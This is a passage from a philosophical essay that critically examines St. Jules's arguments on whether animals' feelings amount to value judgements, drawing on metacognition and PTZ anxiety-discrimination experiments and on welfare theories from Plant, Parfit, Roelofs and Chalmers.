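Kubala's example is less decisive for belief-like preferences than for beliefs about value in general. When Rafael denies that football is a worthy pursuit, he may mean that it does nothing for humanity. He could still think that tonight's match is worth watching for him, and by St. Jules's definition that would be a belief-like preference. Kubala considers whether such things have only personal value, but he compares personal value to the sentimental value of a tattered childhood doll, which depends on a relationship nobody else has with it. Surely something can be good for you without being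 special to you in that way. Still, Rafael's cheering wouldn't tell us whether he holds this more modest opinion. We would have to find out whether he stands by it when he is calm and has other things to do.

### If an appearance is enough

If belief-like preferences can include appearances of value, as St. Jules allows, Joan can have both her dread and her good opinion of her work without contradiction, because appearances can conflict with beliefs. The basic argument would then only have to show that feelings present things as good or bad, not that pain responds to reasons or that animals affirm anything.

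Schroeter and colleagues think that even this is hard to establish. They say we should attribute a representation to a creature only if doing so helps explain something we couldn't otherwise explain. By this standard, the magnets in Dretske's bacteria represent nothing, since we can fully explain the bacteria's movements by how the magnets turn them and how they swim. A defender of perceptual theories has to show that an animal's fear of a hawk does more than make the animal run. Carruthers would answer that feelings guide decisions and correct expectations because they carry information about value. That is a good reply if it is true of the animal in question, but it makes the conclusion depend on how the animal's mind works and not just on whether the animal feels bad.

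Counting appearances as belief-like preferences also makes the conclusion less surprising, because such preferences then include attitudes that people reject, such as the flyer's fear. Suppose a friend cancels her ticket because she is frightened. He has acted on how things seem to her, but she could reasonably complain that he has ignored what she prefers. Her belief that the trip is worth making expresses her own view in a way that her fear does not.

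This matters less for an animal that has no considered view for its feelings to conflict with. If it seems to a rat that its paw is in a bad state, and nothing else in its mind conflicts with that appearance, we wouldn't be ignoring the rat's real opinion by accepting the appearance. But that would only make the pain the closest thing the rat has to an opinion, which is a weaker claim than saying the pain is an opinion.

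## Does judging something bad take more than feeling bad, and do animals have what it takes?

If a rat's pain is only the closest thing it has to an opinion, the pain must lack something that a real opinion has. In his second essay, St. Jules considers what that might be. For each suggestion, he asks whether people need it to judge that something is bad, and whether animals might have it too. A more demanding requirement is more likely to exclude rats, but also more likely to exclude people making ordinary judgements.

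St. Jules warns against concluding that animals lack a capacity because nobody has found it, since often nobody has run the right experiment. Allen (2004) gives an example in *Animal Pain*. In 1998 the philosopher Gary Varner published a table of features relevant to pain in seven groups of animals. It listed firm evidence for nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli, only in mammals and birds, and firm evidence against them in reptiles and amphibians. But biologists had already described nociceptors in a marine snail, and others soon reported them in frogs. St. Jules suggests giving an untested capacity a probability of something like 10%, unless there is a strong argument against it.

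### Thinking "that's bad"

The patient in the dentist's chair could silently put her opinion into words, but a rat has no language. So if judging something bad means consciously thinking that it is bad, a rat might feel pain without judging anything to be bad.

Many conscious judgements involve no reasoning or deliberation. When you stub your toe, you think "Ow!" or "That hurts!" without weighing any evidence. St. Jules thinks the unpleasantness itself could count as a judgement, just as those words do, because it is already a conscious expression that something is bad.

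He also points out that some people report having no inner speech or mental images, or hardly any. They seem otherwise normal, and it would be absurd to say that they have no opinion about whether to have a tooth treated. If we reply that they think by talking, writing, drawing or signing, then it doesn't matter whether a thought occurs inside the head, and a rat's squeal, which the rat can hear, might count as its way of saying "That hurts!"

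The squeal is a weak comparison. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, distinguish reporting how one feels from yelping or pulling away. People learn to report their feelings, adapt the report to the question asked, and use it to inform an observer. A yelp is innate and stereotyped, and would happen even without an audience.

The case of people without inner speech is stronger, but it shows only that judging doesn't require inner speech. Such a person can still tell the dentist she wants the treatment, explain why, and rearrange her week around it. She has whatever inner speech normally expresses. We can't conclude that a rat has it too just because the rat also lacks inner speech.

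Words also let people think about bad things that aren't happening, as when the patient dreads the drill the night before. *Internally Triggered Experiences of Hedonic Valence in Nonhuman Animals* examines whether animals can similarly find a remembered or expected event pleasant or painful. It reviews evidence that when an animal's brain runs through a past or expected experience, this activity is coordinated with activity in areas involved in reward and fear. If a rat consciously feels afraid as its brain runs through the route to the hot plate, it is doing something quite like thinking of the plate as bad.

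### Knowing how sure you are

Another suggestion is that judging requires some awareness of one's own confidence. The patient can be certain or only fairly sure that she needs the treatment, and if she is unsure she can ask for a second opinion. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking "metacognition".

Robert Hampton tested two rhesus monkeys for it in an experiment he published in 2001. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose between two symbols on a screen. One symbol led to a memory test, in which picking out the original picture earned a peanut and a mistake earned nothing. The other let the monkey skip the test and get a less appealing food pellet. On a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test.

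If the monkeys could tell when they had forgotten the picture, they should have skipped those tests and done better on the ones they chose to take. Both monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take. They also skipped more often when Hampton left out the picture, so there was nothing to remember. One monkey met every criterion he set, and the other met all but one.

The simplest alternative explanation is that an animal learns which stimuli rarely lead to a reward. If it has to classify tones as high or low and skips the ones in the middle, it may just have learned that it is rarely rewarded for answering those, without noticing that it is unsure. This explanation doesn't fit Hampton's experiment so well, because his monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before they saw it. But a weak memory of the picture might make a monkey skip the test in the way that a faint scent makes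 a dog give up a trail, and neither animal would need a view about its own mind to do this.

There is also evidence from other animals, including pigeons and rats, which are more likely to look for information or avoid a decision when a human observer would call them uncertain. Sometimes this behaviour follows signals in their brains more closely than it follows the stimulus. St. Jules cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Michael Beran, who thought researchers were starting to agree that associative learning can't explain all such results. Beran also thought it unclear whether the animals were representing their own mental states or only the world. The philosopher Joëlle Proust calls the less demanding possibility "procedural" metacognition, in which an animal monitors how well its thinking is going without representing it as thinking.

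Procedural metacognition may be enough for St. Jules, especially if the animal feels it. He says that curiosity, surprise and the feeling of knowing track what an animal knows, and that some animals may have these feelings consciously. But the experiments test memory and perception rather than value, and a rat that can tell when it is unsure which lever gives a reward may never doubt that its burnt paw is bad.

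It also isn't clear why a judgement about pain should need this kind of monitoring. People who think "That hurts!" don't usually check how confident they are, and would find it odd to be asked. Monitoring matters when we could easily be wrong, as with a memory or a difficult diagnosis. I think metacognition would be good evidence that an animal has opinions, but we shouldn't require it.

### Judging that one judges

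A stricter version of this idea is that the rat must attribute the judgement to itself, by thinking something like "I believe that this is bad". It would then need a concept of belief and some idea of itself as having a mind. Davidson thought that even having beliefs requires a concept of belief. Someone could reject his view but still think that *judging* requires one.

St. Jules asks where the self-attribution is when someone says "That's bad" without mentioning herself or her beliefs. If she attributes the judgement to herself unconsciously, it's unclear why that should matter. If she does it consciously but without words, we would want to know what this feels like and whether some animals experience something similar.

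The requirement may also lead to a regress. Attributing a judgement to oneself seems to be a way of judging that one has made it. If every judgement needs a self-attribution, this second judgement needs one too, and so on, so nobody could ever finish judging that a toothache is bad. Someone could stop the regress by denying that the self-attribution is a judgement. But then it would be a state that has content without being a judgement, and we might wonder why the rat's pain couldn't be enough without a self-attribution.

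Few animals would meet this condition, and passing the best-known test of self-awareness doesn't show that an animal does. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, to find out whether it recognises the marked body as its own. Cleaner wrasse, a small fish, have passed. Mason and Lavery take this as strong evidence that the fish are aware of what they see and of how their bodies are moving, because they have to match the two. But they don't think that passing requires a concept of self, and it certainly doesn't require the fish to think about its own beliefs.

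### Teaching pigs to report anxiety

A more plausible requirement is that the rat have a general concept of badness. Judging that a burn is bad means grouping it with other bad things, such as hunger or a fight, and a rat might feel each of these without ever grouping them. St. Jules replies that feeling bad could itself be how an animal applies its concept of bad. He adds that some animals can recognise at least one kind of bad feeling whatever causes it.

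The main evidence comes from experiments with pentylenetetrazole (PTZ), a drug that causes convulsions at high doses and anxiety in people at lower ones. Carey and Fry (1995), in *Evaluation of animal welfare by the self-expression of an anxiety state*, trained four young male pigs in a box with two levers. At first a pig got food for pressing one lever 20 times, then the other 20 times, and so on. Once the pigs were alternating reliably, each session began with an injection of either PTZ or salt water. After PTZ, only one lever delivered food, while after salt water the pig had to alternate as before.

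Before the tests began, each pig had to make no wrong choices in four out of five sessions with PTZ, and no more than one in ten in four out of five sessions with salt water. The experimenters then exposed the pigs to things they might meet on a farm or at a slaughterhouse, and let both levers deliver food. A pig that felt as it did on PTZ should prefer the drug lever, and a pig that felt normal should keep alternating.

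| What the pig encountered | Pigs that preferred the drug lever |
|---|---|
| A smooth wooden floor instead of wire mesh | 3 of 4 |
| A rubber ball in the food bowl | 2 of 3 |
| A temperature of 5°C instead of 20–22°C | 2 of 4 |
| Two strange pigs in its home pen | 2 of 4 |
| The smell of urine from a sow in heat | 2 of 4 |
| The smell of a freshly killed pig | 2 of 4 |
| The smell of a strange boar's secretions | 1 of 3 |
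| Twenty minutes in a moving trailer | 1 of 3 |
| A recording of a barking dog | 1 of 3 |
| The smell of thymol, a plant extract | 0 of 4 |

Changes in the lighting and a recording of ordinary sounds from the pigs' barn had no significant effect either. The barking made all three pigs stop pressing, and only one started again during the session. A recording of a squealing pig made two out of three stop.

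St. Jules describes this as generalising from drug-induced anxiety to anxiety in general. But across the nine situations that had any effect on lever choice, the pigs preferred the drug lever in only 16 of 32 tests. Carey and Fry attribute this to differences between individuals, since all four pigs could still tell PTZ from salt water throughout the study. They may be right, as some people are nervous in lifts and others aren't. But without a measure of anxiety other than lever choice, we can't distinguish a calm pig from an anxious one that failed to recognise the feeling.

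The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Carey and Fry compared the number of presses on each lever, but the pigs pressed in runs of 20. A pig that chose the drug lever seven times out of ten would press it 140 times and the other lever 60 times. That split would be strong evidence against chance if each press were a separate choice, but seven out of ten choices is much weaker evidence.

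Alternating is also harder than staying with one lever, because the pig has to remember which lever last delivered food. A distracted pig might just press the lever that had delivered food most often in the past. This would usually be the drug lever, since it delivered all the food in PTZ sessions and half of it in the others. The strange floor could therefore have produced the same result by confusing the pigs, even if they hadn't recognised any feeling.

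### Were the animals detecting anxiety or an oncoming seizure?

Since PTZ can cause convulsions, an animal might recognise the beginnings of a seizure instead of anxiety. Carey and Fry (1993), in *A behavioural and pharmacological evaluation of the discriminative stimulus induced by pentylenetetrazole*, tried to rule this out in an earlier study of pigs. They repeatedly paired a tone with a mild electric shock. Later the tone alone made the pigs respond as if they had been given PTZ, although a tone doesn't cause seizures. Diazepam, an anxiety drug, blocked the effects of both the tone and PTZ. Ethosuximide, an epilepsy drug, did not stop the pigs from recognising PTZ.

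Pharmacologists had already done similar experiments with rats around 1980. These rats had one lever for PTZ and another for salt water, so a confused rat had no easier option to fall back on. They learned the difference in 30 sessions on average, and then the experimenters gave them other drugs:

- Cocaine and strychnine, which can cause anxiety, made the rats press the PTZ lever. Amphetamine did not, so the rats weren't just detecting that they were stimulated.
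- Most of the other convulsant drugs had at most a partial effect. Bicuculline, for example, did not make the rats press the PTZ lever.
- Several kinds of anti-anxiety drug stopped the rats from recognising PTZ. The doses needed were related to the doses that work in patients.
- An anticonvulsant with no effect on anxiety did not stop them, although valproic acid, which doctors use for epilepsy, did.

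Andrews, Turski and Stephens (1989), in *Does the pentylenetetrazole (PTZ) cue reflect PTZ‐induced kindling or PTZ‐induced anxiogenesis?*, complicates this apparent evidence for anxiety. Small doses of PTZ, each too weak to cause a seizure, eventually cause seizures if an animal keeps getting them. This process is called kindling, and animals in these experiments get many doses during training. In the study's rats, a drug blocked recognition of PTZ only if it also prevented kindled seizures, whether or not it was a drug for anxiety. The paper concluded that it is difficult to separate PTZ's kindling effect from its anxiety-producing effect in this kind of experiment.

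So control drugs don't settle the matter. Diazepam reduces both anxiety and seizures, and a drug that prevents one kind of seizure might not prevent kindled ones. The effects of other drugs also vary between studies. Caffeine didn't make rats press the PTZ lever in the 1980 study, but high doses did make rats press it in *Cue dimensionality in the three-choice pentylenetetrazole-saline-chlordiazepoxide discrimination task* (1991).

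The best evidence comes from causes of anxiety that aren't drugs. Mason and Lavery describe rats that had learned to press one lever when given PTZ and then pressed the same lever after meeting a cat. Other rats had learned to press a lever when they had an alcohol hangover, and they also pressed it during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour time shift like jet lag. It is hard to see what meeting a cat and being given PTZ have in common for a rat other than something like fear.

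They might have bodily effects in common, such as a faster heartbeat. In 2025 neuroscientists reported that rats can use states of their own bodies as cues as effectively as external ones. The work involved both PTZ and isoproterenol, a drug that speeds up the heart. A rat might therefore press the lever because its heart is racing. On some theories of emotion, recognising such changes is a large part of recognising fear, but it is not the same as recognising that something is bad.

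### Does the rat know that anxiety is bad?

Even if rats can recognise anxiety, they might do so unconsciously. People with blindsight, whose brain damage leaves them with no visual experience in part of their visual field, can still guess correctly about things they say they can't see. Pigeons with much of their brains removed can still learn to use coloured lights as cues. Mason and Lavery therefore ask whether a rat that picks the right lever is only guessing, as people with blindsight do.

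They suggest making the task harder. Unaware people and birds get at most 60 or 70% of such choices right, so experimenters could require more than 90%. They could also penalize wrong answers and let the animal opt out, as in Hampton's experiment. Or they could impose a delay, because people with blindsight can avoid an obstacle in front of them but fail if they have to wait two seconds first. Carey and Fry's training roughly met the first condition, but they used a much weaker standard to score the tests with surprises from farm life, and their pigs could not opt out.

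Even with these improvements, the experiments could show that a rat has a general category for anxious states without showing that it classifies them as *bad*. The rat has learned that when it feels a certain way, the left lever delivers food. It could learn this about a feeling that it doesn't mind at all, just as drivers learn to stop at red lights without thinking that red is bad.

In the three-choice experiment, rats learned to press one lever after receiving PTZ, another after salt water, and a third after chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug. When they were given morphine or alcohol, they pressed the salt-water lever. If they had been sorting their states into bad, neutral and good, and if morphine felt good to them, we might have expected them to press the chlordiazepoxide lever after morphine. They seem instead to have been recognising more specific feelings.

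St. Jules could find no studies of whether animals generalise from anxiety to other unpleasant states, such as pain, disgust, anger, hunger or frustration. He thinks it fairly plausible that they would, if all unpleasant states feel alike in some way. Pain and hunger often make animals anxious too, so a test would have to be designed carefully. One could train rats to press the same lever when they were in pain and when they were anxious, and then see which lever they chose when they felt sick. If they also pressed it when they were pleasantly excited, pressing it might only mean that something unusual was going on.

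Mason and Lavery propose another experiment that could help. Rats can remember the order in which they came across a series of smells in different places. An experimenter could put rats in a different state at each place, for example by making them hungry at one and threatening them with injury at another, and then test whether they could pick the place where they had felt worse. A rat that could do this would be comparing different kinds of state, such as hunger and fear, by how bad they were, which is much closer to having a concept of badness.

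Some animals also feel bad about what happens to others. Hens react to the distress of their chicks, though apparently not to that of adult hens they know. Rats will free a trapped companion, but they help less when given an anti-anxiety drug, which suggests that their own distress is part of why they help. St. Jules thinks that human ideas of good and bad, including moral ones, may be elaborations of what such animals have. That's a reasonable guess about where our concepts came from, but a concept can develop from something that isn't a concept, just as writing developed partly from pictures.

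### Seeing a reason as a reason

A concept of badness covers only part of what people take into account. The patient's toothache counts in favour of treatment, and so does her wish to eat toffee again. She might seem to need the more general concept of a reason, or of something that counts for or against an action, to weigh these against each other.

In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Silverstein distinguishes the ability to deliberate about what to do and act on the result from what he calls normative self-governance, the ability to identify reasons and respond to them *as reasons*. Many philosophers think that deliberation depends on normative self-governance, and so that anyone who reasons about what to do must be looking for a justification. Silverstein explores two ways of avoiding this conclusion. If either succeeds, an animal might be able to work out what to do without having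 any idea of a reason.

Silverstein imagines someone with a phobia who flees in panic when a fire alarm sounds. The alarm is a good reason to leave, but he says it just sets off the panic, without the person registering it as a reason. A rat that shrinks from a hot plate might also be reacting without registering the heat as a reason to move.

St. Jules disagrees about the fire alarm. He thinks that feeling afraid is one way of registering that the alarm counts in favour of leaving, and that having one's attention seized or getting ready to run might be others. Silverstein could reply that the phobic person would have fled from a harmless bell in the same way. That shows only that fear can be mistaken about reasons, as beliefs can.

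Coetsee's *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* offers St. Jules some support. She argues that Huckleberry Finn feels Jim's situation "pointing" him towards helping, and that this is why he deserves credit for helping Jim against his own judgement. She compares him to a young jazz pianist who feels one chord leading to the next without any beliefs about musical reasons. If Coetsee is right, someone can appreciate a reason as a reason through a feeling, without explicitly believing it is one.

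Not every bad feeling about something is a judgement that it is bad. Coetsee describes Juliet, who sees her cousin Tybalt punch Benvolio and is disturbed that Benvolio is in pain. She tries to make Tybalt stop, although she can't say why he should. Her other cousin Silas, a psychopath, also tries to stop him, because the sight of people in pain makes Silas feel itchy. Even if Silas pays attention to the same things as Juliet and acts just as quickly, he doesn't appreciate Benvolio's pain as a moral reason, because he feels only an itch.

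Coetsee argues that what a state does can't be all that matters, because Silas's itch does everything Juliet's concern does. This is an objection to functionalism, but perhaps not to St. Jules's view. Silas misses the moral reason because his itch has nothing to do with what is bad for Benvolio. But the itch still seems to be a good reason to do something for his *own* sake, and he appreciates that reason. A rat in pain likewise needs to register only what is bad for itself.

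Coetsee's account may not show that the rat makes a judgement, because it is about appreciating reasons *without* believing that they are reasons. On this account, the rat has more than a bare reaction, but what it has may still be only an appearance.

St. Jules knows of no evidence that any animal has a concept covering pleasure and displeasure together, or attraction and aversion together. He doubts that rats would put pleasure and displeasure in one category, because the two feel so different. Rats might more easily notice that pleasant and unpleasant stimuli both hold their attention, but this would mean noticing something about their own minds, which is a relatively sophisticated ability. Training might give a rat such a category, but St. Jules points out that it wouldn't have the right role, because the rat wouldn't use it in everyday decisions.

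An animal can weigh reasons without a concept of a reason. A thirsty rat that smells a cat near the water may hesitate, approach and retreat because it is both thirsty and afraid. It can do this without representing thirst and fear as two things of the same kind. Shoppers similarly weigh price against taste when they choose a cheese, though most of them have never thought about reasons in general. So judging doesn't seem to require a concept of a reason, and the patient would still think her toothache was bad if she lacked that concept.

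### Acting on principles

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard sets the highest standard that St. Jules considers. She thinks people can govern themselves by principles because they can step back from an urge and ask whether it is a good reason to act. The patient who feels an urge to leave can ask whether her fear of drills is a good enough reason to lose a tooth. Korsgaard thinks other animals can't do this. A rat may fear the plate and avoid it, but in her view it can't ask whether it should act on its fear.

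St. Jules replies that this would exclude too many people. Moral particularists don't think right and wrong depend on general principles, and many people who admire virtue care more about having the right feelings than about following rules. Others do the calculations but still decide by how they feel. Animals might take only that last step, which he calls a limiting case of the same process.

People's gut feelings may owe more to principles than this suggests. In another of Coetsee's examples, a teacher called Dez is reluctant to let a student do extra work for credit. Then she remembers that she recently let another failing student do it, and concludes that refusing would be unfair. After years of such cases, she may see what is fair without thinking it through. Her earlier reasoning still shapes her decision, and she can explain it if someone asks, whereas a rat's fear of the plate did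 not develop from reasoning.

Korsgaard can also say that what matters is being able to step back, whether or not one does. Someone who goes with her gut has usually decided to trust it, or could decide not to. That does seem to be a difference in kind between people and rats.

But this is a difference in self-government, and we can make judgements without governing ourselves very well. A three-year-old who spits out her broccoli and says "Yucky!" has surely judged that it is bad, though she has no principle about vegetables and can't ask whether disgust is a good reason to leave them. Korsgaard's standard is therefore a poor test of who can make judgements, though it may be a good test of who is responsible for what they do.

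### How likely is it that mammals have belief-like preferences?

St. Jules thinks feelings may well be enough for judging something bad, but may also lack something important to judging, such as metacognition or a general concept of good and bad. He gives a 30–80% probability that conscious hedonic states and felt desires, together with simpler capacities, are enough for belief-like preferences. He is 80–95% confident that mammals in general have such feelings.

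If the two claims are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get the probability that mammals have belief-like preferences just by having feelings. This ranges from 24% (0.3 × 0.8) to 76% (0.8 × 0.95). St. Jules treats this as a lower bound, because mammals might meet some of the stricter conditions even if feelings aren't enough.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on assuming that the two claims are independent. For any two claims with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both are true can be as low as *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and as high as the smaller of *p* and *q*. St. Jules's lowest figures give 10–30%, and his highest give 75–80%. So without assuming independence, the range is 10–80%.

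The claims that mammals have conscious feelings and that they make judgements may not be independent. Some philosophers think a feeling is conscious only if its owner is aware of having it. On their view, fewer mammals have conscious feelings, but any that do are already monitoring their own minds, so they are more likely to be making judgements. But someone with a broad view of what counts as a mind will probably be inclined to accept both claims.

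His overall guess for mammals is higher, at 40–90%, because he thinks they have more than feelings. He says rats seem able to recognise anxiety, and he expects many mammals to have feelings such as curiosity and uncertainty. If no mammal has belief-like preferences without conscious feelings, we can divide this guess by the 80–95% probability that a mammal has conscious feelings, pairing low with low and high with high. The probability that a mammal *with* conscious feelings has belief-like preferences is then 0.4/0.8 to 0.9/0.95, or 50–95%. The extra abilities have raised this from 30–80%.

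That seems generous, particularly at the top. The anxiety experiments don't show that rats classify anxiety as bad, and the metacognition experiments aren't about value. Both sets of experiments make it more likely that mammals have rich minds, but most of the stricter conditions remain untested or unmet.

St. Jules guesses that there is a 30–80% chance that birds have belief-like preferences. He found no experiments on whether birds can recognise anxiety, but he expects that they can, because there is good evidence that they have working memory and can direct their attention voluntarily. For other animals, he suggests multiplying the probability that they have conscious feelings by at least 30–80%. A 20% chance that bees have conscious feelings would imply at least a 6–16% chance that they have belief-like preferences.

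The 80–95% figure for mammals' feelings is also open to question. Allen points out that critics can find a difference for every similarity between human and animal pain, and that such comparisons stay weak until we have a theory of what connects the similarity to consciousness. A better theory could raise or lower the estimate.

It's less clear what could change the 30–80% figures. St. Jules calls them fairly arbitrary, because he is uncertain about the definition as well as the animals. They are his personal judgements, and they depend partly on how we should use a word, which we could still dispute if we knew everything about the animals. Someone who counts any appearance of value as a belief-like preference could choose a figure well above 80%, and someone who thinks that judging takes a general concept of badness could choose one well below 30%, without disagreeing about anything that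 happens in a rat.

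## What would follow for animal welfare if feelings were value judgements?

Hedonists would have little to change, because they think welfare consists in pleasure and displeasure. They already hold that a burn is bad for a rat if it hurts, whether or not the hurting is also a judgement. The basic argument matters more to people who think an individual's own judgements determine how well its life is going. Their theories seem to leave out most animals, but could include the rat if its pain is a judgement of the right sort.

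### Can a dog be satisfied with its life?

According to the life satisfaction theory, your life goes well to the extent that you judge it to be going well. Researchers usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the UK Treasury uses the answers as its main measure of wellbeing when appraising policies. In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2025), the philosopher Michael Plant says that the theory's appeal rests on subjectivism, the view that each person decides what makes her own life go well. If a miserable, struggling painter judges that her life is better than it would be if she became an accountant, subjectivists would say that it is better.

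Dogs don't seem to judge how their lives as a whole are going. Plant imagines that you are cold one winter and set fire to your dog, Fido. Fido howls, but he can't judge that his life as a whole is going worse, so the theory implies that you haven't made him worse off. Plant rejects the theory because he finds this implication absurd.

He thinks that judging a whole life takes a sense of oneself over time, standards for how one wants one's life to go, and the ability to weigh everything together. He suggests the mirror test as a quick check for self-awareness. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed it, while giant pandas, sea lions and several primates have failed. Cleaner wrasse have also passed, so the test may not be a good guide to which animals can assess a life. If global preferences are what Plant says they are, St. Jules would also expect an animal to be able to recall its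 past and imagine possible futures.

L. W. Sumner, a leading defender of the theory, says that a creature only needs to be able to experience its life as agreeable or disagreeable. That would include every animal that can feel pleasure or pain. Plant replies that such an animal can have attitudes towards parts of its life, but not necessarily towards its life as a whole.

We might instead ask how Fido would judge his life if he could, though it's unclear why that judgement should settle what is good for him, since a dog who could make it would be a very different animal. Plant adds that we could ask the same question about Mount Everest. St. Jules thinks we can answer the Everest objection by letting the imaginary, thinking mountain consider only what the real one cares about, which is presumably nothing. He is inclined to agree with Plant about Fido, because even if we knew everything Fido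 cares about, we still wouldn't know how to weigh it all on his behalf.

Another option is that happiness is good for everyone and life satisfaction is an additional good for those who can judge their lives. Fido would then still have welfare, but happiness would be good for people whether or not they think it is, which subjectivists deny. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, an earlier draft of Plant's paper, raises a further problem about evolution. One of our ancestors must have been the first that could judge its life, and its parents must have been almost as intelligent. It would be strange if a second kind of welfare had suddenly appeared in the child.

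The basic argument offers subjectivists a simpler reply. If Fido's agony is his judgement that something is terribly wrong, they can agree with him without adding a good that he never endorsed. But this reply still requires his agony to be a judgement about his life.

### A verdict based on the present moment

St. Jules suggests that, as a limiting case, an animal might have a global preference that takes only its immediate concerns into account. In principle, a person could likewise judge her life only by how she feels at the moment, and sincerely believe her judgement. Someone with severe amnesia, who has forgotten her past and can't form new memories, might have little else to go on. If she is in pain and says that her life so far has been bad, we would probably accept this as her opinion of her life.

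This comparison is weak because the woman's judgement is about her life, even though she has little evidence about it. She knows that she has lived for years, even if she can't remember them. If evaluativists are right, a rat's pain presents its paw as being in a bad state, which isn't a judgement about the rat's life. Even a low mood, which isn't about any one thing, needn't be about a whole life.

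St. Jules also suggests that an animal's global preferences might be its dispositions to feel good or bad in certain circumstances. People's global preferences are mostly dispositions too. A man who has just lost his child may be too overwhelmed to assess his life, but he is still worse off by his own standards, because he would judge his life to be worse if he thought about it. This is a good reason not to require that animals assess their lives often in order to have global preferences. But the man's disposition is to judge his life, and a rat may only be disposed to react to whatever is happening to it.

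If a rat's pain is a judgement of its life, we also need to explain why the dental patient's pain isn't a judgement of hers. St. Jules says that people may have several global preferences at once, or that their more comprehensive judgements may supersede their feelings. The second answer brings back the problem about our ancestors, unless these judgements supersede feelings by degrees.

Treating feelings as value judgements might help subjectivists answer another of Plant's objections. If your opinion of your life settles how well it is going, you could have a perfect life by deciding that all that matters is that Paris is the capital of France. Nobody can stop a burn from being unpleasant just by deciding to. But judgements we can't change at will raise a different problem. Plant describes a gay man who grew up in a deeply religious family and believes that his relationships are wrong, a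 belief he wants to give up but can't. If beliefs he can't control settle how well his life is going, it is hard to see in what sense he is the authority on it. The same would be true of someone whose unwanted pains were authoritative judgements about her life.

### Parfit's addictive drug

A subjectivist could avoid these difficulties by counting judgements about parts of a life as well as about the whole. Derek Parfit's example against a similar theory of desire shows why this is risky. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of your life, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if you have to wait more than an hour, and you have a lifetime's supply. The doses are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

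On a theory that adds up satisfied desires according to their strength, the injection makes your life much better. If satisfying each morning's craving is worth 10 points, you gain 3,650 points a year, which might make up for losing your job or your friends. Few people would want this life. Parfit suggested counting only global desires, which are about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You crave the drug each morning, but you don't want to be an addict, so on this version of the theory addiction can count as making your life worse. Plant thinks this version is the same as the life satisfaction theory, because judging how your life is going means comparing it with how you want it to go.

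If cravings are judgements of value, Parfit's problem about addictive drugs also affects theories of welfare based on judgements. Each morning you judge that the drug is good, and then you get it. St. Jules would let your global preferences, the ones about your whole life, decide, because overriding them seems alienating and paternalistic. But he doubts that they are a special kind of state, since we probably use much the same mental processes to choose a meal as to choose a way of life.

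If someone made a rat crave a drug every morning and then supplied it, we couldn't explain why the injections do it no good by saying that it would rather not be an addict, because a rat has no such view. Pallies offers a different explanation. He changes the case so that the addict clearly gets no pleasure from the drug or from the thought of it. At regular intervals, the addict has an urge and presses a button on his wrist to release a dose, which makes the urge go away. Pallies concludes that he is no better off than someone with neither the urges nor the drug. We can say the same about the rat without deciding what it thinks of its life.

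### Roelofs on reasons to act

St. Jules thinks that hedonic states, felt desires and belief-like preferences may each matter in themselves, while choice-based preferences probably matter little. He would care about an animal that suffered even if it had no belief-like preferences, so his concern for animals doesn't depend on the basic argument. But if there are several kinds of welfare, someone has to decide how much pain outweighs a frustrated plan, and he doesn't expect to find a way of weighing them that isn't arbitrary.

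The philosopher Luke Roelofs's theory might treat them as one kind. Roelofs holds that a being matters morally if it has conscious states that present it with reasons to act. Pain makes escape seem called for, a craving can make its object attractive, and the thought that a friend is in trouble can make it seem right to help. A being with such states has reasons from its own point of view, and we can act on them for its sake. If it understood what we could do, it could sincerely ask us for help.

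In this theory, "motivation" means more than whatever causes behaviour. A reflex can move a rat's paw without making anything seem worth doing. A creature that felt pain but could not act would still count, because its pain would be suited to motivate it.

If Roelofs is right, it matters much less whether a rat's pain is a judgement. A burn that merely *seems* bad gives the rat, from its own point of view, a reason to act, even if the rat can't affirm anything and has no general concept of badness. Doubts about evaluativism would still matter, because if unpleasantness is only a command, it is unclear whether the rat has a reason from its own point of view or is merely caused to act.

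### Beings with goals but no feelings

Roelofs's theory is broader than the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. To test whether this breadth is right, David Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure or displeasure. They don't enjoy fine food, but they may want to advance science, help those around them or start a family. Carruthers had earlier imagined Phenumb, a man with conscious goals who feels nothing when he achieves them or fails to. St. Jules thinks such beings could believe that things matter without *feeling* that they do, and he thinks we should care about these beings. He adds that some people with brain damage or unusual genes, or some future AI systems, might be like this.

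A Vulcan matters on Roelofs's theory if her thoughts make certain actions seem worthwhile to her. For example, she might see that a vaccine would save lives and take this as a reason to work on it. Chris Heathwood describes a being that probably wouldn't qualify. It plays chess well and tries to win, but winning doesn't appeal to it and losing doesn't bother it. It pursues victory the way the chess computer Deep Blue did. Heathwood thinks such a being doesn't benefit from winning, and most people would probably agree.

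St. Jules says that the Vulcan believes her goals matter and the chess player doesn't, but he recognises that this is hard to reconcile with a functional account of belief. The basic argument allowed that acting as if something is bad is enough for believing that it is. If so, the chess player believes that losing is bad, since it does everything it can to avoid losing. St. Jules is willing to say that it might then matter a little. Someone who finds this unacceptable should require that things *seem* good or bad to a believer. This would exclude the chess player and include the Vulcan, as well as the rat if its pain makes the burn seem bad.

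Pallies doubts that the Vulcan is really different from the chess player. He imagines three people who collect rare flowers with equal determination:

- An ordinary collector is hopeful when she sets out, mildly annoyed when she fails, and pleased when she succeeds.
- A second collector behaves in the same way, smiles included, but her experience is like placidly watching a film of someone else's search.
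- The third is a Vulcan.

The second collector is conscious, but Pallies says that she is no more excited about flowers than his toaster is about toast. So being conscious while pursuing a goal isn't enough for caring about it. The Vulcan is supposed to care, although she has no more emotional ups and downs than the second collector. Pallies asks what in the Vulcan's experience makes the difference, and he asks Roelofs the same question.

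Pallies also has an example against the obvious answer, that the Vulcan consciously thinks finding the flower would be good. Eva's parents always told her that walking to work through the park is better than walking through the city. She still believes it, values the walks and sees them as good for her, but she takes no pleasure in them and never looks forward to them. If she gradually lost this opinion, she wouldn't seem to lose any welfare.

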